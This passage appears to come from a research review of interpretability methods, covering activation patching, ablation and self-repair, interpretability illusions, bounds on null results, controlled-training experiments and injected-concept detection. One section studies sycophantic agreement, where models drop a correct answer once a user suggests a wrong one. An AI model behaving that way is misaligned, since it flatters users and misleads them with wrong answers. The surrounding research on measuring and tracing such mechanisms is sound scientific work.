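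Zhou's controlled experiment shows the limits of treating a large interaction as a sign of a new mechanism. Pairs of models learned to give identical answers in formats such as JSON, but one model in each pair received ordinary instructions and the other received codes such as "::DAX::". The codes were invented for the experiment, so any link between them and the formats had to be new. The interaction was larger with codes in all six pairs, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. But the interaction itself was negative in two of the three Llama models trained on codes, so a model can evidently learn a new link without showing a positive interaction.

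A hybrid can also behave unlike either of the models it combines. In one of Laubrock's comparisons, activations from the fine-tuned model lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model itself scored −0.04. Copying activations between models without changing the input serves as a control, because it measures the disruption caused by combining the models alone. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses this control in its tests of how models carry digits in arithmetic.

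### Half the effect in the same heads

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer a question correctly but switch to a wrong answer when the user suggests it. They used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and started from 2,476 multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and engineering. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly, still answered correctly when the options were rearranged, and got wrong after a user's suggestion.

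To find the heads responsible, they copied each head's output from a run without the suggestion into a run with it. Let the gap be the logit of the correct answer minus that of the suggested one. The effect of a head is

(gap after patching − gap with suggestion) / (gap without suggestion − gap with suggestion)

so 1 means that the patch completely undoes the suggestion. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, two sets of heads stood out. Heads in the first 17 layers carried the user's opinion, and heads in the last 15 retrieved the answer. Patching the four strongest opinion heads together cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

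Chen and colleagues then repeated the search in the base version of Llama. They removed the chat template from the prompts. They also replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)", because a base model may not take "I" to mean the user. They used the new wording for the instruction-tuned model too, but kept its chat template.

| | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer retrieval) |
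|---|---|---|
| Shared among each model's ten strongest | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects between the models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, instruction-tuned | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, base | 0.051 | 0.117 |

Two random sets of ten early heads would share about 0.2 heads on average, so an overlap of seven is strong evidence that the base model already had much of this mechanism. The late heads are a positive control. Their effects were almost identical in the two models, so the rewritten prompts and the patching evidently worked in the base model.

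The average effect is 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the instruction-tuned model. This is a difference of degree, and the true difference may be smaller. The comparison favours the instruction-tuned model because it uses that model's ten strongest early heads. Three of the base model's ten strongest heads are not among them, so the base model's own top ten must average at least 0.051. A regression across all early heads gave a slope of 1.33, which suggests a smaller amplification.

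The measure also divides each head's effect by the total shift in that model. The lower figure therefore means that these heads account for a smaller share of the base model's shift. It does not measure how easily the base model changes its answer. The experiment used only questions on which both models changed their answers, so it could not have shown that the base model has no mechanism for doing so.

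With the new wording, the prompt with the suggestion contains "The answer is (B)" and ends with "The answer is (", so a model could also produce B just by repeating the earlier phrase. Chen and colleagues checked that the opinion heads in the instruction-tuned model were not typical copying heads. The same result in the base model would strengthen the case for reuse.

The mechanism does not generalise fully. The opinion signal was spread over more heads in Mistral and Gemma. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", Llama relied on largely different heads, and Gemma changed its answer on only 12 usable questions, too few to analyse.

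### A direction measured before training

A stronger design takes the measurement before the training that is supposed to create the mechanism. Gupta and Gupta (2026) did this in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* for context grounding, a model's tendency to follow a supplied text that contradicts what it learned in training. They computed a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by taking its average activations when it followed the text and subtracting its average activations when it answered from memory. They then trained nine versions of the model, five by reinforcement learning, three by supervised fine-tuning and one by preference optimisation.

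The starting model, tested on 1,089 facts it knew, followed the text in 55.8% of the cases where it clearly chose one answer. Preference optimisation raised this rate to 64.6%, and supervised training on conflicting texts raised it to 62.0%. On a second set of questions, which resembled the preference-trained model's training data, that model's rate rose from 58.6% to 96.4%. Reinforcement learning had little effect.

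Gupta and Gupta also searched for the important heads independently in six of the trained models by ablating each of the 336 heads in turn. Each model shared seven or eight of its top eight heads with the starting model. A comparison task, recalling facts from memory, shared none.

The next table shows how often models followed the text when Gupta and Gupta added or subtracted either the direction taken from the model before training or a random direction of the same length. Each row uses 131 to 168 questions.

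| Model | Intervention | Measured direction | Random direction | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Add | 56.9% | 46.0% | +10.9 |
| After preference optimisation | Subtract | 42.5% | 70.1% | −27.6 |
| After supervised training on conflicts | Subtract | 26.7% | 67.2% | −40.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B after preference optimisation, layer 15 | Subtract | 59.5% | 79.2% | −19.6 |
| The same Llama model, layer 21 | Subtract | 78.0% | 79.8% | −1.8 |

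The first row is the best evidence for reuse. At that strength, adding the direction without any training gave about 35% of the gain from preference optimisation. But the test used few questions, and the 10.9 points correspond to about 15 of them.

The subtraction results are harder to interpret because the intervention removed more than training had added. Subtracting the direction lowered the supervised model's score to 26.7%, far below the 46.7% that the starting model scored without intervention on a slightly different set of questions. Subtracting the same amount from the starting model would show how much of the drop is related to the gain from training. Subtraction also made the models more likely to give no clear answer.

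In the two Llama rows, the direction had a large effect at layer 15 and almost none at layer 21. A researcher who tried only layer 21, the layer used for the smaller Qwen model, could easily have concluded wrongly that the mechanism was absent.

Gupta and Gupta also had problems with measurement. They scored answers by the words in them, and these scores agreed only moderately with another model's judgements. In one experiment, the estimated effect changed from −4.0 to −16.2 points when they kept the intervention from affecting which questions were counted. They ran each intervention on only one training run.

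"Pre-existing" here means present in an instruction-tuned model. The audit is good evidence that later training reused heads and a direction already in that model, but the base model might have lacked both.

### Amplifying a preference that earned no reward

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, started from two true base models, both Qwen3, and controlled exactly what training rewarded. The models read long sequences of letters produced by a random process with hidden states. To predict the next letter well, a model needs a belief state, a running estimate of which hidden state the process is in. The base models could predict the next letter from the sequence alone, though imperfectly.

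The six letters formed three classes of two, and reinforcement learning rewarded only the correct class, so the reward did not favor either letter within a class. Training still multiplied the log-odds between the two letters by ten to twenty when there was no penalty for moving away from the base model. A strong enough penalty returned the log-odds to about their original values.

Suppose the base model's log-odds are 0.5, so it chooses one letter 62% of the time. Multiplying them by 15 gives 7.5, and the model then chooses that letter 99.9% of the time. A mild preference has become an almost fixed rule that depends on the sequence, but Li and colleagues conclude that training amplified a computation the model already had.

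This doesn't happen in every network. Without the penalty, small transformers that Li and colleagues trained from scratch usually settled instead on one letter per class, regardless of the sequence.

The small models also show why a researcher should fit a direction or subspace separately in each model. Training with the penalty rotated the relevant subspace by 20 to 77 degrees. Patching along the old subspace transferred 78% to 88% of the effect, compared with 94% to 97% for a newly fitted one, and a probe fitted before training failed completely. Similarly, a researcher who tests the base model using a direction from the fine-tuned model could underestimate or miss a mechanism that the base model has.

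### Why ablation can miss a mechanism

Other components may compensate for an ablated one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model that had not been trained to cope with missing parts. When they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, a later attention layer contributed more to the correct answer.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation for single heads in several families of models:

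self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution to it

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely between texts, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of self-repair came from the step that rescales activations before the output. Removing a head tends to shrink the total activation, and rescaling then amplifies what remains. Rescaling can therefore mask the effect of an ablation even in a model that has no dedicated backup.

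Self-repair can distort a comparison between models. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 in both models, but other components compensate for 0.4 of that in the base model and only 0.1 in the fine-tuned one. Ablation would then show effects of 0.1 and 0.4, making the head look four times as important after fine-tuning. Measuring the head's direct contribution as well would reveal the error, at least for heads that act directly on the output. For heads that act through others, one can ablate a whole group, including the likely backups.

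Patching has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues found that the rest of the network undid a patch at a single layer or position, so they patched every layer at all positions up to the chosen position.

### Why patching can create a mechanism

The opposite error is to activate a pathway that the model never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a tiny example. A network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes

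output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

so the output equals x. Only the third value does any work. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second has a connection but is always zero.

Patching from an input of 3 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two values equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The patch produces this output by using the variation in the disconnected value to switch on the silent one, even though it appears to have found where the network stores its input.

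Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on a task that Sutter and colleagues also used, naming the person who receives something. They measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Patching a whole layer component slightly increased that preference, an effect of −8%. Patching one trained direction within the component had an effect of 46.7%, which fell to 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that couldn't influence the output. A direction in the main stream of activations between layers passed the same test, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

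*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. It attributes the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Later evidence suggests that the risk depends on the method and the model. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), many kinds of intervention produce activations outside a model's natural range, which may or may not do harm. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by planting silent pathways in four language models, so that they knew which interventions relied on them. For a task about gendered pronouns, they trained a direction in models whose planted pathways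 were easiest to detect, and 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly from those pathways. The distance between a patched activation and natural ones did not reliably identify these cases.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of relying on abnormal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task, when the search deliberately excluded the genuine direction. Liu and Chen's test can miss pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range, so even the low percentages don't rule out reliance on abnormal activity.

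If patching along a trained direction makes a base model refuse, the model may have an idle refusal mechanism, or the patch may have connected components that never otherwise work together. The mechanism is the model's own only if some ordinary input can trigger it. A researcher could look for ordinary prompts that produce similar activations and check whether the model refuses them. Patching whole heads is less likely to mistake a connection made by the patch for an existing mechanism, because it doesn't involve searching for a direction that produces refusals.

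### How to report that an effect is absent

A claim that ablation or patching has no effect is sound only if the experiment rules out every effect large enough to matter. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses the smallest effect that would count as the mechanism being present, and afterward checks that the whole confidence interval lies below it.

Suppose patching a set of heads in a fine-tuned model raises the log-odds of refusing by 2.0. The researcher decides that an effect of 0.2 in the base model, a tenth as large, would count as the mechanism being present. Suppose also that the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.

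| Prompts | Average effect in the base model | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | −0.18 to 0.38 | Undecided, although not significant |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.34 | Undecided, although significant |
| 800 | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.17 | Absent by the chosen standard |
| 800 | 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.97 | Present, at 45% of the strength |

The first and third rows have the same average, but only the third supports a claim of absence, even though its effect differs significantly from zero. To have a 90% chance of getting an interval entirely below 0.2, the researcher would need about 260 prompts if the true effect were zero and about 1,050 if it were 0.1.

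Gupta and Gupta applied this logic to test whether reinforcement learning's effect on grounding was smaller than 4.4 percentage points, the gain from supervised training on conflicts over a matched control. The 95% intervals for two methods ran from about 0 to 1.2 points and from −0.8 to 4.1, so both passed. But the 4.4-point limit was an estimate from the same study, with an interval of 3.4 to 5.5 points, and the second method would have failed with a limit of 3.4.

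Small samples rarely support such a bound. The study of digit carrying found no sign that later training had changed how its model represents a carry, but it had only 15 suitable pairs of problems. With that many, a 95% confidence interval extends more than half a standard deviation on either side of the average.

The interval covers only sampling error. Layer 21 was the wrong layer to test in Gupta and Gupta's Llama model, and more questions would only have produced a more precise estimate of almost no effect there. The researcher still needs positive controls to show that the intervention would detect a weak mechanism.

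When a search covers all 1,024 heads, each interval has to be about twice as wide to keep the chance of any error at 5%. Even if every head has an effect below 0.2, their combined effect could be large. To claim that a base model lacks a mechanism with many small parts, such as the gates thought to help some models detect injected concepts, a researcher has to patch those parts at the same time and put an upper bound on their combined effect.

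## Can absence be guaranteed by how the model was trained?

Searching a finished model is hard partly because nobody knows what it learned in training. The alternative is to control the training data so that it contains nothing that would teach the base model the mechanism. In the formula for null results, this raises p, the probability of absence before any search. With p = 0.95, a null result from a test with a sensitivity of only 0.6 gives a 98% probability of absence. How high p can get this way depends on how far models generalise beyond their training data.

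### A model with a known history

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, 2026) pretrained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on an invented rewriting game. The game has 20 symbols, and each rule replaces one symbol with a string of two to six symbols. No two rules produce the same string. Applying a rule forwards is an expansion, and undoing it is a contraction. The pretraining text was chains of randomly chosen expansions and contractions, one rule per step.

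For post-training, the team expanded a single symbol several times and had the model contract the result back to that symbol. Reinforcement learning rewarded any attempt that had the right format and ended with the right symbol, whether or not the steps in between obeyed the rules. Attempts could be at most 256 tokens long, which left enough room at Difficulty 1 for a solution that undid one rule at a time. Such a solution was one step too long at Difficulty 2 and four steps too long at Difficulty 5, so the model needed shortcuts.

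Because the rules are known, the team could classify every step the model wrote. Suppose the rules include a → bc, b → dff and c → ae:

| Step | Type | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| dff → b | Primitive | Undoes one rule |
| bae → a | Macro | Combines two successive contractions, ae → c and bc → a |
| dffae → bc | Parallel | Makes two independent contractions at once |
| dfa → c | Spurious | Follows from no combination of rules |

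The pretraining text contained only primitive steps. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems at Difficulty 1, three at Difficulty 2, one at Difficulty 3 and none at Difficulties 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. Macro steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered primitive steps by about iteration 12,500, and parallel steps came later.

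Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts worked faster at first but soon levelled off, and many of the resulting shortcuts were spurious. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference with a simple comparison. If a type of step appears in k₁ of n₁ successful attempts at a problem and k₀ of n₀ failed ones, reinforcement learning favours it when

k₁/n₁ − k₀/n₀ > 0

whereas imitation never sees the failures, and so copies any spurious step that happens to occur in a success.

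This is good evidence that post-training can produce procedures that the pretraining text never contained, but weaker evidence that the base model never produced them. The base model's four successes at Difficulty 2 and 3 must each have included a shortcut, valid or spurious, because primitive steps alone can't solve those problems within the limit. At the hardest levels, zero successes in 32,768 attempts is still consistent with an average success rate of up to about 0.009%.

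The classification also covers only what the model writes. A base model trained on long chains might work out the result of two contractions internally before writing the first one. Reinforcement learning would then have taught it to skip writing a line. Patching experiments on the base model could test this, and they would take little compute in a network this small.

### What pretraining had to supply

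Abdulsalam and colleagues then varied the pretraining and kept the post-training the same. They multiplied the weight of every available contraction by a number ρ. With three expansions and one contraction available, for example, the chance of a contraction is 1/4 at ρ = 1 and 4/7 at ρ = 4. A higher ρ gives more contractions and longer runs of them.

Models pretrained with a low ρ never reliably developed macro or parallel steps, and neither did a control model that saw about as many contractions as the ρ = 2 model but in shorter runs. These shortcuts were new as single steps, but they therefore depended on, and compressed, sequences of contractions that the base model had learned in pretraining.

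In a second experiment, the team had Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, simplify logic circuits. They replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens, taught the model what each gate did, and showed it how to eliminate one gate at a time. They then tested it on four levels of 40 problems each, where one-gate steps would not fit. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at the four levels, with 16 attempts per problem. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts per problem.

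Qwen's pretraining data surely covered logic, so the model might have matched the new tokens to operations it had already learned. One result counts against this. The trained model correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required, X OR (Y XOR Y) → X, in 7 of 9 circuits, but it did not apply the textbook absorption law, (X AND Y) OR X → X, in any of the 11 circuits where it would have helped. A model relying freely on logic learned in pretraining would probably have used both, although 11 circuits is a small sample.

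### Withholding the combination

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, withheld combinations of skills but not the skills themselves. They gave 25 string functions meaningless names, such as func_16 for one that removes repeated adjacent letters. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct first solved problems with the definitions provided. Yuan and colleagues then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to learn what each name meant.

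The model then underwent reinforcement learning on nested pairs of functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)). The tests used functions that had not appeared in any of these pairs. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on nests of three functions, and from 1% to 15% on nests of four. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy on nests of three near zero. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that training on separate mathematical skills rarely carries over to problems that combine them. When the model was trained to imitate successful solutions to nested pairs, its accuracy on nests of three never exceeded 2.6%.

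The types of error the model made also changed. Before this training, more than half of its errors on three-function problems came from ignoring the nesting entirely. Afterwards, none did, and most came from carrying out a single function incorrectly.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model learned a new skill, but they withheld only combinations of these particular names. Llama's pretraining data must have included a great deal of code with nested function calls, and the model was already instruction-tuned before the experiment began. Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly object that it is hard to tell whether such a model has learned composition or amplified something pretraining already supported. The transfer results are consistent with either explanation. Training on nested string functions raised accuracy on three-number arithmetic puzzles from about 17% to 35%, but only in a model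 that had already learned the basic arithmetic task.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, report that no new reasoning patterns emerged in their experiments. They taught an instruction-tuned Qwen model to solve symbolic arithmetic problems forwards from the start or backwards from the result, choosing the method for each problem at random. After reinforcement learning, the model used whichever method suited the problem and scored at least 95%, while models taught only one method levelled off at 50% to 60%. The paper describes this as selection among existing strategies. But the random assignment gave the model no reason to link a type of problem to a method, so reinforcement learning may well have created that link, even though the model already knew both methods.

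### Missing parts and missing routes

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separates two reasons a model might fail at a combined task. It may lack one of the parts, or it may have every part but no route that joins them. Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134. Every test problem combined both operations in a sequence of two to four steps.

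Qu trained three small models on different material, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded before and after it.

| Lessons | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
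| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |

In the third row, all three models could carry out F and G almost perfectly, but two never learned to combine them. Being able to carry out each one is therefore not enough to ensure that a model learns to combine them through reinforcement learning.

Gemma is the exception. It had failed in all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, but that doesn't show that it built a route from nothing. When Qu checked the training problems, Gemma had solved six of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each, a success rate of roughly 0.005% per attempt. At that rate, 9,600 attempts would produce no success more often than not.

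The models in the second row were trained on G only as part of combined examples. When asked to carry out G alone, they scored 0% or 1%, although they used it correctly in some complete solutions. A researcher who tested G only in isolation, without knowing how the models were trained, would have concluded that they lacked it.

In models pretrained from scratch, the amount of exposure also seems to matter. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, varying how many of the simple problems came from a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning on both settings failed to transfer to the second when it had made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, but worked with 1%, even on problems ten times as long as the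 simple ones. So a filter that leaves a subject at 1% of the pretraining data may leave enough for reinforcement learning to use, while 0.1%, or 10 million tokens here, may not be enough.

These experiments show what post-training can do, but not that it created a particular mechanism in a particular chat model. They are a reason not to presume too strongly that post-training reused a mechanism from the base model, especially when the mechanism is a new connection between components the base model already had.

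### Planted mechanisms as controls

A model can't have learned during pretraining what func_16 does, because Yuan and colleagues chose the name afterwards. Mechanisms that link such names to functions are therefore useful for testing methods that compare models. If a method finds the link in the base model, that result is a false positive. If a researcher plants 50 such links through fine-tuning and the method finds 10 of them in the base model, the estimated false-positive rate is 20%. Links planted during pretraining can serve as positive controls for estimating the method's sensitivity.

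The researcher also has to check that the model learned the planted mechanism from the intended data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) do this for influence functions, which estimate which training examples were responsible for an output. They train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with a grammatical construction or fact removed. They then look for test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong. They test whether influence functions point to the removed text only after this check. On average, the examples identified were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact.

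A mechanism planted by fine-tuning usually reuses parts the base model already had. The original Llama could remove repeated letters when given the definition of func_16, so a search that finds this procedure in the original model is correct. Fine-tuning added only the link from the name to the procedure. Similarly, the invented fact "Mira Tolven was born in Warsaw" links a new name to a city through a relation, both of which the base model already represented. Researchers should therefore record which parts of the planted mechanism are new before running the test, and score each part separately.

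For refusal, one could train a base model to decline any request that mentions an invented substance. This would create a new link from the substance's name to refusing, using refusal wording the model already had. But a link triggered by one word is probably easier to locate than one triggered by harm in general, so a method that passes this control could still fail on the real mechanism.

### Open data and saved checkpoints

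Few researchers can pretrain a large model for each claim. If the developer has published the training data, researchers can at least search it for examples of the behaviour, and with a small model they can remove the examples and train again. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reduces the compute needed by combining many such experiments in a single training run. One experiment used a saved checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B to find 1,000 passages the model had memorised, then removed exact copies of them from the pretraining data.

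Researchers can also use checkpoints to learn what a model must acquire in pretraining before a given kind of post-training works. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from partway through pretraining. Checkpoints that could solve more problems in repeated attempts beforehand could generally solve more afterwards. To test a novelty claim, a researcher could apply the same fine-tuning to early and late checkpoints. If the mechanism forms only from the late ones, it depends on something learned in between, and comparing the two could help identify what. If it forms equally easily from all of them, the later pretraining probably contributed little.

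Removing text from the training data doesn't always prevent a model from learning what that text teaches. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The new model could still finish about 40% of the passages. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments remained in the data, and some passages followed patterns, such as counting, that the model could continue without having seen them. Stricter filtering reduced the figure to about 1%.

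### When models know more than their data should teach

A model can have an ability that its training data were supposed to exclude, either because the data contained examples of it after all or because the model generalised from other data. Better filtering can solve only the first problem.

Matta, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Dango* how much English a model can learn from the Japanese portion of a web corpus. Their 1.8-billion-parameter model, trained on that portion, chose the grammatical sentence in 91.7% of English pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The training data contained a good deal of English, including translations. After the team removed 30% of the documents and many English-heavy lines from the rest, a new model scored about 65%. They had deliberately left in short English phrases of the kind that Japanese speakers see every day.

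Both problems appear in talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). It contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so later text must have got through the filter. It can also write very simple programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, if the prompt contains examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, which a model could well acquire from old mathematics books.

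Linguists study this kind of generalisation by training otherwise identical models on data with and without a construction, a method that *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls filtered corpus training. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Misra and Mahowald in which models still learned phrases like "a beautiful five days" after every example had been removed, because related constructions remained. They also describe an experiment by Oba and colleagues in which models learned the grammar of invented words from direct examples but not from indirect ones. Finding out whether a model will fill a given gap therefore requires testing the filtered model for the ability.

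Refusal is hard to filter out of pretraining data. Deleting every conversation in which an AI assistant declines a request would still leave novels, court reports and advice columns, where people often refuse to help with something because it would hurt somebody. A model could learn to connect harm with refusing from any of these. The meaning of func_16 is much easier to keep out, because it is arbitrary and no other text implies it.

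## Is the ability to notice injected thoughts absent before post-training?

Some chat models can sometimes detect that a researcher has added a steering vector to their activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this ability to a circuit in a Gemma model and reports that the circuit "is absent in base models". The evidence for this claim is unusually varied, combining prompting, ablation, patching, dictionary latents and controlled training.

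The training data can't show whether a model could notice injected thoughts before post-training. Pretraining text could teach a model to refuse, but neither pretraining nor ordinary post-training includes injected vectors. Lindsey (2025) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that whatever detects them must therefore have developed for some other purpose. That could have happened in either phase.

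### How to inject a thought

Lindsey introduced the experiment, called concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", the researcher records a model's activations at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activations for 100 other words. The researcher then tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials, and asks whether it detects one. On injection trials, the researcher multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer, while control trials leave the activations unchanged.

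If the model then names bread, that is not surprising, because steering a model towards bread makes it talk about bread. Answering "yes" is more interesting, because a bread vector has no obvious connection to the idea of having received an injection.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to notice one. The base models Lindsey tested made such false claims fairly often, and none had a success rate higher than its rate of false claims. Lindsey concluded that post-training is "key to eliciting" the ability, which leaves open whether the mechanism was already there. Macar and colleagues make the stronger claim that the mechanism was absent before post-training.

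### When detection appears in training

Macar and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, usually at strength 4, and had another language model judge whether each answer claimed to detect something. The post-trained model claimed a detection on about 39% of injected trials and on no control trials. The base model claimed one on 42.3% of control trials and on 39.5% to 41.7% of injected trials at strengths up to 4, so it claimed detections no more often with an injection than without one.

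OLMo 3.1 32B has public checkpoints from each stage of training. The base model and the checkpoint with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) both made many false claims of detecting an injected thought. The checkpoint after direct preference optimisation (DPO) was the first to make almost none while still detecting some injections.

To find out which parts of DPO mattered, the team ran its own short training experiments, mostly on the OLMo SFT model. Each experiment made one pass over 5,000 pairs of answers. The scores below are the detection rate on injected trials minus the false-claim rate on control trials.

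| Model | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| OLMo, official SFT version | −11.5 ± 2.4 |
| OLMo, official DPO version | +9.8 ± 0.5 |
| SFT version after short DPO | +14.4 ± 1.6 |
| SFT version after short DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 ± 2.8 |
| SFT version after short DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 ± 3.2 |
| SFT version after imitating only the better answers | −13.5 ± 3.6 |
| Base OLMo after short DPO, without SFT | +8.4 ± 1.4 |
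| Base Gemma | −2.7 ± 1.2 |
| Base Gemma after short DPO, best of three settings | +4.6 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma, official post-trained version | +38.2 ± 1.5 |

### Evidence carriers and gates

Each layer of a model has attention heads and an MLP, which processes each token position separately. In post-trained Gemma, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any component, when the output of the layer-45 MLP was replaced with its average from runs without injection. This MLP was also the only component whose output clearly raised detection when copied from a run with injection into a run without it. In base Gemma, no single component had a meaningful effect in either experiment.

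Macar and colleagues then decomposed the MLPs with transcoders, which are dictionaries that read an MLP's input and reconstruct its output. They found two groups of latents that matter:

- Gates push the answer towards "No". They are most active without an injection and become less active as the injected vector gets stronger, whether the researcher adds or subtracts it. A graph of their activity against strength looks like an upside-down V.
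- Evidence carriers become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they turn the gates down. There are hundreds of thousands of them. Some are specific, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections and informal transitions.

An injection therefore seems to produce a "yes" by removing the push towards "no". Resetting fewer than 200 gates to the levels they have without an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Resetting about 441,000 carriers cut it from 38.6% to 13.8%. The 200 latents that push hardest towards "Yes" made no measurable difference.

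### Absent or weaker?

Macar and colleagues call the circuit absent in their abstract, but their measurements of individual gates are less clear-cut. They describe the upside-down V of the main gate as "substantially weaker" in the base model. For a second gate, at layer 45, they write "absent" in the main text and "substantially weaker" in the appendix. They write "absent" in both places only for a third gate, at layer 50.

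All of these measurements come from transcoders trained on the post-trained model. Macar and colleagues applied them to every version of the model to compare the same latents, which is reasonable for describing what changed. But if the base model has a similar gate along a somewhat different direction, these transcoders would show a weak gate or none. Training a transcoder on the base model would be a fairer way to look for such a gate.

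The prompt's format may also matter. The team read the gates at the last token before the answer. In the post-trained model's prompt, this token belongs to the chat template, but the base model's prompt was plain text with the labels "User" and "Assistant". Reading the post-trained model's gates on the same plain text would show how much of the difference comes from the format.

The ablation results are less informative than they seem, because the base model's answers showed no overall dependence on the injection, so ablation had nothing to reduce. The patching results are more informative. Both experiments estimated detection from first-token probabilities instead of full answers.

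### Would the test have worked on a base model?

In this set-up, an injection did not raise base Gemma's average rate of "yes" answers. Even if the ±1.2 is a standard error, the 95% interval runs from about −5.1 to −0.3 points. It is still unclear whether the set-up would have revealed the mechanism if the base model had it.

Macar and colleagues computed the base model's concept vectors from the base model itself, so a mismatch between the two models' vectors can't explain the failure. They also gave the post-trained model the same kind of plain text as the base model, and it still made no false claims, though it detected fewer injections.

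In another control, however, they presented the experiment to post-trained Gemma as a story, or as a scene between characters called Alice and Bob, and it too claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected. A model can therefore have the whole circuit and still fail the test if it treats the question as fiction, as a base model may well do.

The scoring could also hide a small effect. The judge counted incoherent answers as failures to detect, and injections can make a model incoherent. Suppose 10% of the base model's answers on injected trials were incoherent and 40% of all its answers on those trials counted as "yes". Then 44.4% of the coherent answers would be "yes", slightly above the 42.3% on control trials.

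Averaging across concepts could hide a larger effect of injection in the base model. Post-trained Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. In the base model, some vectors might raise the probability of "yes" and others lower it, leaving the average unchanged. The log-odds of "yes" on individual trials would show this, but Macar and colleagues do not report them for the base model.

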